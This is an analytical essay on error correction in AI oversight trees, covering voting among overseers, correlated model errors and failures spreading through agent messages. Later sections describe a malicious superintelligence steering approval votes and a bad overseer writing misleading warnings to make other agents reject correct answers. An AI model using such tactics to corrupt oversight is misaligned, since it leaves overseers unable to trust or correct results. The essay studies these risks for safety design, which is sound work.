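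Separate subtrees can survive a miscount because the next vote up compares results that rest on different counts. With shared subanswers, no higher vote corrects a miscount. The six-level tree has 1.1 million counts, so keeping their contribution to the tree's error below 0.1% requires the miscount rate v to be less than about one in a billion. A computer can achieve that when checking whether two numbers are equal, but it is far less clear that a person or a model could when deciding whether two written replies mean the same thing.

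If the counter is a judge who compares answers, the judge need not be very good, provided that repeated judgments are independent. Sunkaraneni and colleagues assume that the judge picks a right answer over a wrong one with probability ½ + σ. The majority of r such comparisons is then wrong with probability at most exp(−2rσ²). If there are three candidate answers, at least one of them right, and each comparison is right 60% of the time, their bound guarantees an error rate of at most one in a billion after about 1,150 comparisons of each pair. The bound doesn't apply to a judge who gets a particular pair wrong every time, and repeating that comparison won't correct the mistake.

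### Alternating capability and reliability

The schemes above build redundancy into a finished tree. Iterated amplification works in rounds, so a designer can also add steps between rounds solely to improve reliability. In 2016 Christiano argued that alternating these steps with the amplification rounds could increase both ability and reliability. He called the added steps reliability amplification. They combine several answerers that usually work into one that fails less often.

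If a team relies on ten calls to the model, a round of capability amplification raises the error rate from ε to about 10ε. A three-way vote then reduces it to about

3(10ε)² = 300ε².

This is smaller than ε if ε is below 1/300, or 0.33%. A model that starts at 0.1% goes to 0.03% after one cycle, then to 0.0027%, and then to about two in ten million. A model that starts at 0.5% goes to 0.75% and then to 1.7%, and it gets worse from there. The pattern is the repeated squaring of concatenated quantum codes, with a threshold at the point where squaring neither helps nor hurts. (In practice the error would stop falling at some level, because the human and the training process also make mistakes.)

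Voting has a cost in ability, since overseers who have to discuss and judge one another's proposals have less time for the question itself. Christiano's answer was to run several capability rounds for each reliability step. The number of rounds needed to make up for the loss doesn't depend on ε. If together they multiply the error rate by a constant K, the vote brings it to 3K²ε², and a full cycle reduces the error if

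ε < 1/(3K²).

There is therefore always an error threshold below which the alternation works, but it can be very low. If three rounds each multiply the error by 10, K is 1,000 and ε has to be below one in three million.

The same idea lets a fixed tree use fewer overseers when they are already very reliable. The tree with six levels and an ε of one in a million is wrong 67% of the time without correction. Suppose we triple its overseers only at the second, fourth and sixth levels below the root, rather than at every level. Each stretch between votes then contains 11 overseers, whose own errors add up to about 11 in a million, and the voted answers from below add almost nothing. The root is therefore wrong about once in 90,000 runs, and every bottom question gets 27 answers instead of 729.

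Christiano regarded the squared error as the best case. It assumes that whenever two of the three overseers are sound, they reach the right answer together. Suppose instead that a bad overseer gets a harmful proposal past two good ones with probability g. One of the three is bad with probability of about 3ε, so the error after the vote is approximately

3gε,

plus a much smaller term for two bad overseers at once. If the good overseers can't tell the proposals apart and the group picks at random, g is one third and the vote achieves nothing. If they miss the harmful proposal one time in six, the vote halves the error. The improvement is now a constant factor, which no longer grows as ε gets smaller.

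For this case Christiano compared exchange rates. Let a capability round raise ability by Δ′ and multiply the error by R′, and let a reliability step lower ability by Δ and divide the error by R. After m rounds and n reliability steps, ability has increased if

mΔ′ > nΔ,

and the error has decreased if

n log R > m log R′.

Some mixture of the two satisfies both conditions exactly when

Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R.

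The left side is the ability gained for a given loss of reliability, and the right side is the ability given up to regain the same amount.

Suppose a capability round raises ability by one level and multiplies the error by 10, while a reliability step halves the error and lowers ability by a fifth of a level. Three rounds add three levels and multiply the error by 1,000. Ten reliability steps then remove two levels and divide the error by 1,024, so the cycle ends one level higher with a slightly lower error rate. If each reliability step lowered ability by two fifths of a level instead, the same cycle would end one level lower, and no other mixture would raise ability without also raising the error. If the reliability steps are three-way votes, nesting ten of them would take 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, calls for one answer. Training a new model to imitate the result of each vote avoids that multiplication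 but adds any errors made in training.

The condition includes the squared-error case. A vote that turns an error rate y into 3y² has R = 1/(3y), which grows without limit as y approaches zero. The right side of the inequality then falls towards zero, so the condition holds for every error rate below some threshold. When R is constant, a smaller ε doesn't help, and whether the condition holds depends on the exchange rates. Christiano thought it plausible but far from certain that they would be favourable.

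In the tree model, a reliability step of this kind after every level gives

q′ ≤ (ε + bq)/R,

which settles at ε/(R − b) if R is greater than b. For ten subquestions and one vote per level, R must exceed 10, and because R is 1/(3g), the two good overseers must let a harmful proposal through less than once in thirty times.

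## What changes when the components are people writing answers?

How often two good overseers let a harmful proposal through depends on how the group decides. In Christiano's 2016 procedure, three randomly chosen overseers talk for a while, and then each proposes an action. They then hold an approval vote, each approving as many proposals as they like, and the procedure picks at random from the proposals with the most approvals.

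If all three overseers are good, any of the proposals will do. If two or more are bad, the group fails, but the probability of this is only about 3ε², because two of the three overseers drawn have to be bad. The important case is one bad overseer and two good ones, which has a probability of about 3ε. Since picking a proposal at random would leave the failure rate at ε, the procedure helps only if good overseers can recognise each other, or each other's proposals, better than chance.

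In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano described the aim as reducing bad days from one in a million to one in a billion. About three in a million groups of three would have one bad member, so to meet that aim, the two good members could let a harmful proposal through in at most one of every 3,000 such groups.

### One bad overseer among three

Suppose the bad overseer votes dishonestly and approves only the harmful proposal. Each good overseer approves their own proposal and judges the other two, with the same chance of misjudging each one. If neither misjudges, both good proposals get two approvals and the harmful one gets one. If one good overseer mistakenly approves the harmful proposal, all three proposals tie at two, and if both do, it wins with three. The table gives the results when these misjudgments are independent.

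| How often a good overseer misjudges a proposal | Chance that the harmful proposal wins | Error rate after the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | about 3ε² |
| 10% | 7.9% | 0.24ε |
| 20% | 18% | 0.54ε |
| 33% | 34% | 1.0ε |
| 50% | 56% | 1.7ε |

In the last row the vote does more harm than good, because the good overseers sometimes approve the harmful proposal and the bad overseer never approves a good overseer's proposal. The result is worst when the good overseers approve everything, because the harmful proposal then gets three approvals, each of the others gets two, and the error rate triples.

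Christiano hoped to turn a small advantage into a large one by repeating the procedure with groups in place of individuals. If misjudgments stay at 10%, five nested votes among 243 overseers would reduce the error more than a thousandfold.

### Three differences from a majority gate

Christiano listed three ways in which this procedure is harder than running a computation three times. One is that a question may have many good answers, whereas all the working copies of a circuit give the same output. In his example there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each overseer picks among the hundred at random. Three overseers will give three different answers 97% of the time. Adding overseers doesn't help. With 10,000, each answer gets about 100 votes, and the bad answer is as likely as any other to come first, so it wins 1% of the time. The error rate can't fall below 1% unless the overseers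 with good answers can agree on one of them.

It is worse if the good answers vary and the mistakes don't. Suppose 90% of overseers are right but divide evenly among 30 good answers, while the other 10% all make the same mistake. Each good answer gets 3% of the votes and the mistake wins with 10%. Extra voters only make this more certain. A theorem in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* on voting along a chain of calls rules out such cases by assuming that each step has a single correct output, which is more likely than any wrong one by at least a margin γ. With n steps and A possible wrong outputs per step, the chain then fails with probability at most δ if each step takes

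(2/γ²) · ln(An/δ)

samples. In the example with 30 good answers there is no positive margin, so the theorem doesn't apply. Approval voting avoids part of the problem, because an overseer can approve a good proposal without having thought of it.

When a question has only one right answer, though, having many possible answers helps. If two overseers are each wrong 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over 1,000 wrong answers, they make the same mistake only once in 100,000 questions. Two matching answers are then almost certainly right.

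The procedure also needs overseers of roughly equal ability. A faulty gate has no more influence on a vote than a working one, but Christiano thought that a malicious superintelligence would probably get its way in a discussion with two friendly humans. Even if the humans reject its proposal, their own two proposals are tied at two approvals each, so its vote decides between them. Suppose 2% of honest proposals contain a serious flaw that only the superintelligence can see. If it votes for a flawed proposal whenever it can, the risk of a flawed decision rises from 2% to almost 4%. Overseers as clever as their opponent could also see the flaw and vote for the better proposal.

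The remaining difference is that overseers lose time to arguing, whereas a gate computes just as well when its output goes to a vote.

### A plan that others can continue

So far the group has made only one decision. Most work takes a series of decisions, and Christiano saw that voting on each one separately would not be enough. Three overseers trying to prove a theorem might each have a different proof in mind. They propose three different first lemmas, and the group picks one. The group then depends on the overseer who knows what that lemma is for. If that overseer goes bad at the second step, the other two can outvote them but can't finish the proof.

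Christiano concluded that the overseers must be able to turn any plan one of them could form privately into a shared plan that the others can carry out. Only two of them would need to share the plan if the third could judge between them when one later failed.

Meyerson and colleagues avoided private plans altogether. Their million-step task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Every call to the model included the previous move, the position of every disk and the rule for finding the next move, so a fresh copy of the model could take over at any point. This was possible because the researchers knew the whole strategy before the first move. They regard tasks where the model has to find the strategy itself as an open problem.

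### Why correction needs fixed values

Restoring steps work in von Neumann's bundles because a bundle is supposed to be either all 0s or all 1s. Von Neumann also considered an analog system, in which the share of wires at 1 stands for a number. A bundle with 3,000 of its 10,000 wires at 1 carries the number 0.3. Each bundle can hold more information this way, and some arithmetic becomes easy, such as averaging two numbers by taking half the wires from each bundle.

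Von Neumann estimated that even a bundle of 20,000 wires has noise of about 1% per operation. If these errors are independent, they typically add up to 10% of the full range after 100 operations. He wrote that after a moderate number of operations, the values are "more likely to resemble a random sampling of numbers than mathematics". Averaging slows this drift but doesn't stop it. With three copies averaged at every operation, the typical error after 100 operations is still 5.8%, and it keeps growing.

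His solution was a restoring step with several fixed levels instead of two. Suppose there are eleven levels, at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and the step moves every value to the nearest one. A single operation would then have to shift a value by more than 0.05 to cause a lasting error. If the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01, this happens about once in 1.7 million operations. With 51 levels, a shift of 0.01 is enough, and nearly a third of operations cause one. Using fewer levels makes the step more reliable but loses finer distinctions. With eleven levels, a true value of 0.34 becomes 0.3, and no later step can recover the difference. With only one level, every value would become the same, and von Neumann pointed out that such a system has no memory.

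He still thought that parts of the nervous system might use analog values, because a signal may cross only about ten connections between nerve cells from the senses to the muscles. Ten operations, each with 1% noise, give a typical error of about 3%. Many deliberation trees would be just as shallow, so they might tolerate some drift.

Text also drifts when language models repeatedly translate it. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. One news item was about a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. With Thai as the other language, the second version was still close to the original. By the tenth, a bus had been fined $50,000 because of a falling rock. By the fiftieth, the fine had become compensation, and by the hundredth, a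 small car had received the money after a collision and an explosion.

Each of these versions is a plausible sentence, so a reader who sees only the latest one can't tell that it is wrong. The drift was much slower with French than with Thai. Tighter instructions and less randomness in the models' output also slowed it but did not stop it. These were small models from 2023 and 2024, and stronger ones would probably drift less.

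### What could fix the value of a text?

Multiple-choice questions come closest to von Neumann's levels, because an overseer picks an option such as B instead of writing a paragraph, and B means the same thing at every depth of the tree. Overseers could also write freely and have a judge match each text to an option, as *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) describes.

Somebody has to write the options for a vote before anyone knows the answer. If the right answer isn't among them, the vote can only settle on a wrong one. Options can also give hints. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* compares models' scores on questions about videos with and without options. A judge rated the free-text answers from 0 to 100. With a pass mark of 60 or higher, the models did better with options in every condition. The gap depends on how strictly the judge marks, but it suggests that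 some correct choices come from the options rather than the video.

A fixed format restricts how an overseer writes an answer but not which answer they can give. In the Towers of Hanoi task, a vote consists of a move and the resulting positions, written as lists of numbers, and two votes count as the same only if they match exactly. The format also helps reveal some failures. Confused reasoning often accompanies bad formatting, so Meyerson and colleagues discard badly formatted replies instead of repairing them.

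However, a format can't carry anything its designer left out, such as a doubt or the reason behind a figure. Exact matching can also reject good answers. *Rethinking Decomposition* (2026) studies models that turn questions into database queries. A strict comparison marked some queries wrong because they returned an extra column along with the right information. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DIANOIA*, avoid this problem for computer code by running each candidate program and judging it by what it does rather than how it is worded. They expect much weaker evidence on open questions where no such test exists.

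When answers are written in ordinary prose, a judge has to decide whether two of them mean the same thing. *D-Mem* (2026), which describes a memory system for AI agents, includes instructions for such a judge. Given three answers, the judge groups them by meaning, so that "Jan 2023" matches "January 2023" but "Paris" doesn't match "London". If at least two match, the judge returns one of them word for word. Otherwise it reports that there is no consensus. This is close to a majority gate for text, and copying an answer avoids the changes in meaning that a new summary might introduce.

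But judges make mistakes, and the tree tolerates very few miscounted votes. In *SciEGQA* (2025), a collection of questions about scientific documents, five model judges compared answers with a reference answer. Their majority agreed with human raters on 184 of 200 answers and disagreed on the other 8%. The humans may have been wrong about some of these, but even a hundredth of that rate, 0.08%, would be slightly above the 0.073% limit for counters in the earlier tree of triple votes.

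Even a perfect judge of meaning would have trouble with questions whose right answers don't all mean the same thing. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) gives the example of naming three cities in Europe. "Paris, Rome and Madrid" and "Oslo, Vienna and Prague" are both correct, but a judge looking for matches would find no consensus.

The other problem is that a judge has to ignore small differences. If three overseers put the solubility of sugar at 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 kilograms per litre, a sensible judge will treat the answers as equivalent and may pass on 2.1. The next judge compares new answers with each other, not with the original value, so small differences can add up to a large one. Judges can remove outliers, but preventing this drift requires restricting answers to fixed levels.

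### Right answers to the wrong question

In von Neumann's model, the function the network must compute is given, and the designer plans the wiring before any gate can fail. In a deliberation tree, fallible overseers write the subquestions as they go, and a subquestion can be bad even when its answer is correct.

Cai, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Think Big, Search Small*, describe a case of this. The question was who the paternal grandmother of Hugh Montgomerie, 7th Earl of Eglinton, was. A large model asked who Hugh's father was (Alexander Montgomerie) and then who Alexander's mother was, which gave the right answer, Margaret Montgomerie. A small model in the same role asked for Hugh's mother instead, and the search model correctly replied that she was Anne Livingstone. The small model then asked for Anne's parents, and the final answer was Helenor Hay. Every subanswer was correct, but they led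 to the wrong side of the family. Voting on the subanswers would not have helped, because every reliable copy would have confirmed that Anne Livingstone was Hugh's mother.

In their experiments, the choice of subquestions mattered more than how well the searches were done. On 3,869 questions that mostly required several facts, replacing the smallest splitter with the largest raised the share of exactly correct answers from 27.9% to 39.2%, with the same small model doing the searches. Upgrading the searcher as well added only 2.6 percentage points.

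In *Rethinking Decomposition*, by contrast, human raters judged 96.9% of 258 subquestions valid, and more errors came from writing the queries and combining the results than from splitting the questions. Splitting may be easier there because a database limits what one can sensibly ask. Even so, about 7% of the original questions had a faulty split. With three subquestions per question, roughly the average in that study, the tree model with three-way votes tolerates a failure rate of only 2.8%.

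The obvious remedy is to vote on the splits as well. Meyerson and colleagues tried this on multiplication. Several copies of a model each proposed two simpler problems and a rule for combining their results, and other copies voted until one proposal had k votes. As k increased, accuracy rose to 100% on five-digit numbers and 95% on six-digit numbers. But the copies also voted on the combined results and on the simplest steps, so the experiment doesn't show how much the votes on splits contributed. Multiplication is also an easy case, because a proposed split can be checked with algebra.

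For open questions, voting on splits has the same problem as voting on answers. One overseer may divide the choice between two transit designs into usefulness, cost and risk. Another may consider each group of residents in turn, and a third may go decade by decade. All three splits could be good, so there may be no majority. The group also cannot take one part from each, because it would count some effects twice and miss others. The voters have to approve a whole split before they know what answer it will produce.

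*Maestro Order* (2026) describes another approach, a program for coordinating models that splits a task only if it can verify each part separately. Before calling any model, the program also checks that the parts have compatible types, for example that a step that needs a date receives one. A type check would not have caught the mistake about the grandmother, because a mother and a father are both people. Checking the final answer against the original question would have caught it, since Helenor Hay was not the mother of Hugh's father. The transit designs have no such simple check.

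Separate subtrees avoid the choice because the vote compares only their final answers. Two overseers who read "paternal" correctly would answer Margaret Montgomerie and outvote the one who answered Helenor Hay. This works only while misreadings are rare, because the vote selects the wrong grandmother if the wording misleads most copies of the overseer in the same way.

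## What happens when every copy fails on the same question?

A misleading wording raises the error rate on one question but not on others. The tree model can't represent this, because it gives overseers a single error rate, ε, for every question. An overseer with an ε of 0.1% may make occasional errors on any question, or may always fail on particular questions, like the gate that always fails on one input pattern in a thousand. A test with many different questions gives the same score in both cases, but a vote among copies corrects only the occasional errors.

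### The error rate on one question

The chance that a fresh copy of the overseer gets a particular question wrong is θ, and ε is the average of θ over all questions. If the copies answer separately, a vote of three on that question is wrong with probability 3θ² − 2θ³, which is lower than θ when θ is below one half and higher when θ is above it. If an overseer gets a question wrong 60% of the time, a vote of three is wrong 64.8% of the time, a vote of five 68.3%, and a vote of 101 about 98%.

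In every row of the next table, a single overseer is wrong 0.1% of the time on average.

| Where the errors fall | 3 votes | 11 votes | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% on every question | 0.0003% | almost 0 | 0 |
| 10% on one question in 100 | 0.028% | 0.0003% | 0 |
| 60% on one question in 600 | 0.108% | 0.126% | 0.167% |
| 100% on one question in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

With more votes, the error approaches the share of questions on which θ is above one half. Call this share h. It can be tiny and still matter in a large tree. If h is one in a million, a tree with 1,111,111 distinct questions meets at least one of them with probability

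1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,111,111 ≈ 67%,

however many votes it takes. Suppose θ is 60% on each of these questions, the tree makes no other errors, and one wrong answer spoils the result. The root is then wrong 49% of the time with single overseers, 51% with votes of three, and 67% with very large votes. To hold the risk to 1% with large votes, h must be below about one in 110 million. That is the same limit that ε had to meet in a tree without any correction.

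These figures assume that all the wrong votes agree, as they must on a yes-or-no question. With more possible answers, the right one can win without a majority. *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces* (McAllister, Sun and Vouk, 1987) studied voting in which the most common of r possible answers wins. If mistakes are independent and equally likely to produce any wrong answer, adding voters helps as long as each is right more often than 1/r. With ten possible answers, the right one would win easily even if each overseer were right only 40% of the time, since each wrong answer would get less than 7% of the votes on average. But if voters are especially likely to choose one particular wrong answer, the system behaves as if there were only a few possible answers.

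A reader commented on Christiano's post about reliability that the scheme seemed to need overseers with a small chance of failure on every input, and that voting would make failure even more likely on inputs where it was already likely. Christiano agreed that his definition requires a benign policy to be benign on all inputs. He treats policies that fail on a small share of inputs as a separate problem, security amplification.

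The reader concluded that the vote must be a defence against overseers whose motives go wrong whatever the question, and then asked why an overseer would ever fail if no input could make it fail. A person might have a bad day, but such a failure is harder to explain in a model, because a model run without randomness always gives the same reply to the same text. Its θ is then either 0 or 1 on every question, so a vote among its copies changes nothing. Another commenter pointed out that combining three identical agents isn't useful.

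### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Engineers met this problem when they tried to protect software with redundancy, because copies of a program contain the same bugs. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a program from the same specification, and a voter takes the majority output. Engineers hope that programs written independently will fail independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this with 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students could use any reference books but were not to discuss the work with each other. A program had to pass 200 random tests, a different set for each student,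 to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared each program's 241 outputs per input with those of a thoroughly tested reference program, counting any difference as a failure.

Most of the programs, 23 in all, were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. One of the Irvine programs failed on 936 inputs, including all 323 on which one Virginia program failed. If those two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

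About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the other two points seen from any one of them are in either the same direction or opposite directions, and more than one student forgot the second case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. That shared mistake made more than one program fail together on only eight inputs, so programs with the same misconception do not always fail on the same inputs.

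Every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, despite the distance between them. Experience didn't prevent these faults either, since the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the shared mistakes. An earlier experiment had already helped to debug the specification, and Knight and Leveson did not blame it. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or that testing removes individual slips more easily than common misconceptions. If testing does work that way, improving an overseer may remove the scattered errors first and leave the shared ones, which voting can't correct.

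Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain why varying difficulty is enough to destroy independence. If one program fails on a random input, that input is probably a hard one, so the next program is more likely to fail too. In the notation used here, two copies are both wrong with probability

ε² + Var(θ),

where Var(θ) is the variance of θ across questions. In the table's second row, two copies are both wrong on one question in 10,000. Independence would predict one in a million.

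The experiment covered one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines. Supporters of N-version programming disputed it, prompting *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Knight and Leveson claimed only that the method may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it never works.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. It used the same specification with 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 48 programs that passed the entry test, 27 never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with an expected 115. The main mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which is too large when the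 points form a long, flat triangle.

Ron and colleagues then tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. Voting cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Of these groups, 11,844 never failed, and the others failed on about 416 inputs on average, with a maximum of 419. Nearly all the remaining failures came from the shared mistake.

A larger vote might have removed that mistake as well. Eighteen programs had between 100 and 1,000 failures, and the number of failing groups is close to the number expected if exactly those 18 shared the mistake. They would be 37.5% of the pool, so the other 30 programs could outvote them. In a pool of only those 18, the same mistake would win every vote.

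### How often do different models make the same mistake?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured shared errors more broadly in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using answers from more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On another set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. Better models aren't necessarily wrong together more often, because they make fewer mistakes overall, but the result fits the idea that as models improve, a larger proportion of their remaining mistakes are shared.

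*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark, found that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If 60% of models miss a question with that much agreement, the shared wrong option gets 52% of the votes and the right one gets 40%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so on about 14% of them a model gave the right answer but the vote did not select it.

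When every model misses the same question, the fault is sometimes in the test. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models missed 160 of about 12,000 questions, and in some cases they agreed because the question or its official answer was flawed. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.96 among stock predictions by three models from different companies. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected if their errors were independent. Unexpected news can prove every forecaster wrong at once, so such a correlation need not come from a flaw in the models.

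These rates are far above one in 110 million, but they come from exam questions and stock forecasts, which are much harder than the bottom questions of a well-split tree, such as whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. The studies show that shared mistakes are common among models, but they don't measure h for simple questions.

### Why testing can't find the rarest failures

Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, calculated how long it would take to measure failures this rare. Suppose a flight control system is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that limit, its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Waiting for one failure would take more than a million years with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

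Redundancy does not remove the need to measure very rare failures. Suppose three versions of a program each fail once in a million runs, which is easy to measure, and the system runs them once a second. If they fail independently, the probability that the majority is wrong is about one in 100 million per hour. If they do not, it could be as high as 1%. The designer therefore has to measure how often the versions fail together, and these joint failures are as rare as the system failures that were impractical to test for directly.

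A long test without any joint failures can still be misleading. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failures. Someone who took this as proof that the versions fail independently would calculate a rate of three failures in 10 billion hours, which is more than 300 times too low. So experiments can show that versions fail together too often, but they can't establish that joint failures are rare enough.

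A model can answer questions much faster than an aircraft can accumulate flying hours. To be 95% confident that h is below one in 110 million, a designer would need about 330 million test questions with no shared failures. Generating that many replies is feasible, but it is hard to know the right answers and to make sure that the test questions resemble the ones that overseers will write inside the tree.

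### What variety has to achieve

Variety among the voters doesn't have to make their errors fully independent. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives a formula for models whose errors depend partly on a common factor with a normal distribution. With unlimited voters, the majority is wrong with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ is the strength of the common factor, from 0 to 1. For an ε of 0.1% and a ρ of 0.5, the floor is about six in a million, and the six-level tree almost always fails. If ρ is 0.3, the floor is about eight in a billion and the tree fails only 0.9% of the time. The exact figures depend heavily on the assumption of a normal distribution, which nobody can check for events this rare.

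In the threshold argument, ε can be replaced by the rate at which voters drawn from the varied pool would get a given question wrong, as long as that rate is below the same limit as before on every question (0.83% for votes of three and ten subquestions per overseer). Questions that exceed the limit must be so rare that the tree is unlikely to contain one.

Using different people as overseers would work well if their blind spots were unrelated. Suppose each person always fails on a random one in a thousand questions. With three people, two of them share a blind spot on three questions in a million, and the six-level tree still fails 96% of the time. With five people, three of them share a blind spot on only one question in 100 million, and the tree fails 1.1% of the time. But real people's blind spots can be far from unrelated, as Knight and Leveson's students showed. In a tree of models,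 the designer would also have to train the models to imitate different people without their common training data giving them all the same blind spots.

*Rewording a question* can only correct mistakes that depend on the wording. Asking for "the father's mother" might have helped the model that misunderstood "paternal grandmother", but rewording can't supply a fact that the overseer doesn't know. It also works only if most of the wordings lead most copies to the right answer. The evidence on varied prompts is discouraging so far. In *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), giving voters different strategies for competition mathematics, such as trying small cases first or working backwards, did not help. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) also found almost no benefit from three styles of prompt. Both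 studies changed the instructions but not the problem, so rewording an ambiguous question might still help.

Mixing different models helped more in the same programming study, which covered 12 models and 224 problems. Votes of five that mixed models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent errors would have given, compared with 24% for votes within one model. Overall, a vote of five raised the share of fully correct programs only from 88% to 91%. Nogueira and colleagues left out very easy and very hard problems. Errors overlapped most on unusual inputs, such as those at the limits of the permitted size. The threshold argument applies only if, on nearly every question, including unusual ones, the models that are right outnumber those that share a mistake.

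*Different ways of splitting* the problem have an advantage that the other remedies lack, because they change which questions the tree asks. If three overseers split a question in the same way, their subtrees meet the same blind spots and every vote above them receives the same mistakes. Suppose instead that each overseer asks different subquestions, so that a blind spot in one subtree is no more likely to appear in the others. In the tree model, a shared failure then acts like a miscounted vote:

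q′ ≤ h + 3(ε + bq)².

With ten subquestions and an ε of 0.1% on ordinary questions, the tree can tolerate any h below 0.073%. If h is one in a million, the error in a voted answer stays at about four in a million at any depth, but the tree in which all copies ask the same questions meets a blind spot two times in three. The overseers must differ in substance to get the lower error. Three plans that all depend on the same difficult calculation share its blind spot, even if all their other questions differ.

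A designer need not apply all these remedies to every question. On a yes-or-no question that copies get wrong 60% of the time, three copies disagree 72% of the time, while on an ordinary question with a 0.1% error rate they disagree 0.3% of the time. Disagreement is therefore a sign that the overseers are stuck, and the tree can respond by sending the question to another model or splitting it differently. But if nearly every copy makes the same mistake, the copies agree and this check misses the error.

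Catching a mistake that every copy makes takes a different kind of check. Littlewood and Rushby describe the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main part has about 100,000 lines of code and was too complex for anyone to plausibly claim that the software was entirely correct. A hard-wired backup, which can also shut down the reactor, is so much simpler that it may have no design faults. If the main part fails on a proportion p of demands and the backup has probability r of containing any design fault, both fail on a random demand with probability at most pr. This holds even if some demands are harder than others, because a backup with no design faults handles the hard ones too.

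Some answers in a deliberation tree allow a check of this kind, such as multiplying two factors to confirm a factorisation. The tree must be able to stop or try again when an answer fails the check. If the check covers every answer and has a 1% chance of containing any flaw, the chance that a wrong answer gets past it anywhere in the tree is at most 1%, however many questions the tree has.

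## What happens when a wrong answer can mislead its reader?

A blind spot makes an overseer wrong on certain questions without making the people who read the answer worse at their own work. The tree model assumes that every failure leaves its readers' abilities intact in this way, as von Neumann assumed for his gates. A wrong input can lead to a wrong output, but the gate still works as well as before, and a later vote can fully correct the error.

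In a message-borne failure, one failed overseer makes another fail by what the message says. Suppose an overseer who wants to do damage should report that 2 kilograms of sugar dissolve in a litre of water. The overseer writes "200 grams" and adds that many tables give 2 kilograms because of an old misprint, so the reader should ignore any answer that repeats it. A reader who believes this has a wrong figure and will also reject the right ones. If the reader passes the warning on, other overseers may do the same.

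A failed overseer can also choose the wording most likely to mislead its reader. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted false claims in teams of language-model agents. A claim seldom spread when they stated it plainly, but it spread far more often when they presented it as company policy or as an urgent security fix.

### When do failures multiply?

Suppose r overseers read what a failed overseer writes, and each of them fails as a result with probability m. The average number of further failures is

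R₀ = rm.

Epidemiologists use the same symbol for the number of people one patient infects. The first failure causes R₀ others on average, those cause R₀² more, and so on. If R₀ is below 1, the average size of the whole outbreak is

1 + R₀ + R₀² + … = 1/(1 − R₀).

An R₀ of 0.5 doubles the number of failures, and an R₀ of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. Above 1, the sum has no limit, and an outbreak can grow until it runs out of readers, though it may still die out early by chance. For example, if every failure has ten new readers and a 20% chance of misleading each one, R₀ is 2, but about 16% of outbreaks die out.

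Wu, Ying and colleagues derive this condition for AI agents in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Their r is the number of other agents that receive a failed agent's work before someone corrects or isolates it. They also found that agents that did little or no harm on ordinary tasks often did harm when they took over a failed agent's unfinished work. We can therefore infer little about m from an overseer's ε measured on honest inputs. The researchers did not observe a full outbreak, and their tests don't measure R₀.

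Xie and colleagues allow for agents that change their minds. In their model a false claim grows at first if

βρ(A) > δ,

where β is the chance that a reader adopts the claim, δ is the chance that a believer drops it in each round, and ρ(A) measures how well connected the network is. (It equals r if every agent has r readers.) An overseer who answers once and stops has no later round in which to recover, so in a deliberation tree the reader has to resist the message at once.

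The direction of the message also matters, because an overseer sends subquestions down to b other overseers. A bad overseer who puts a misleading argument into every subquestion therefore has an R₀ of bm. With ten subquestions, m must be below 10% to keep R₀ below 1.

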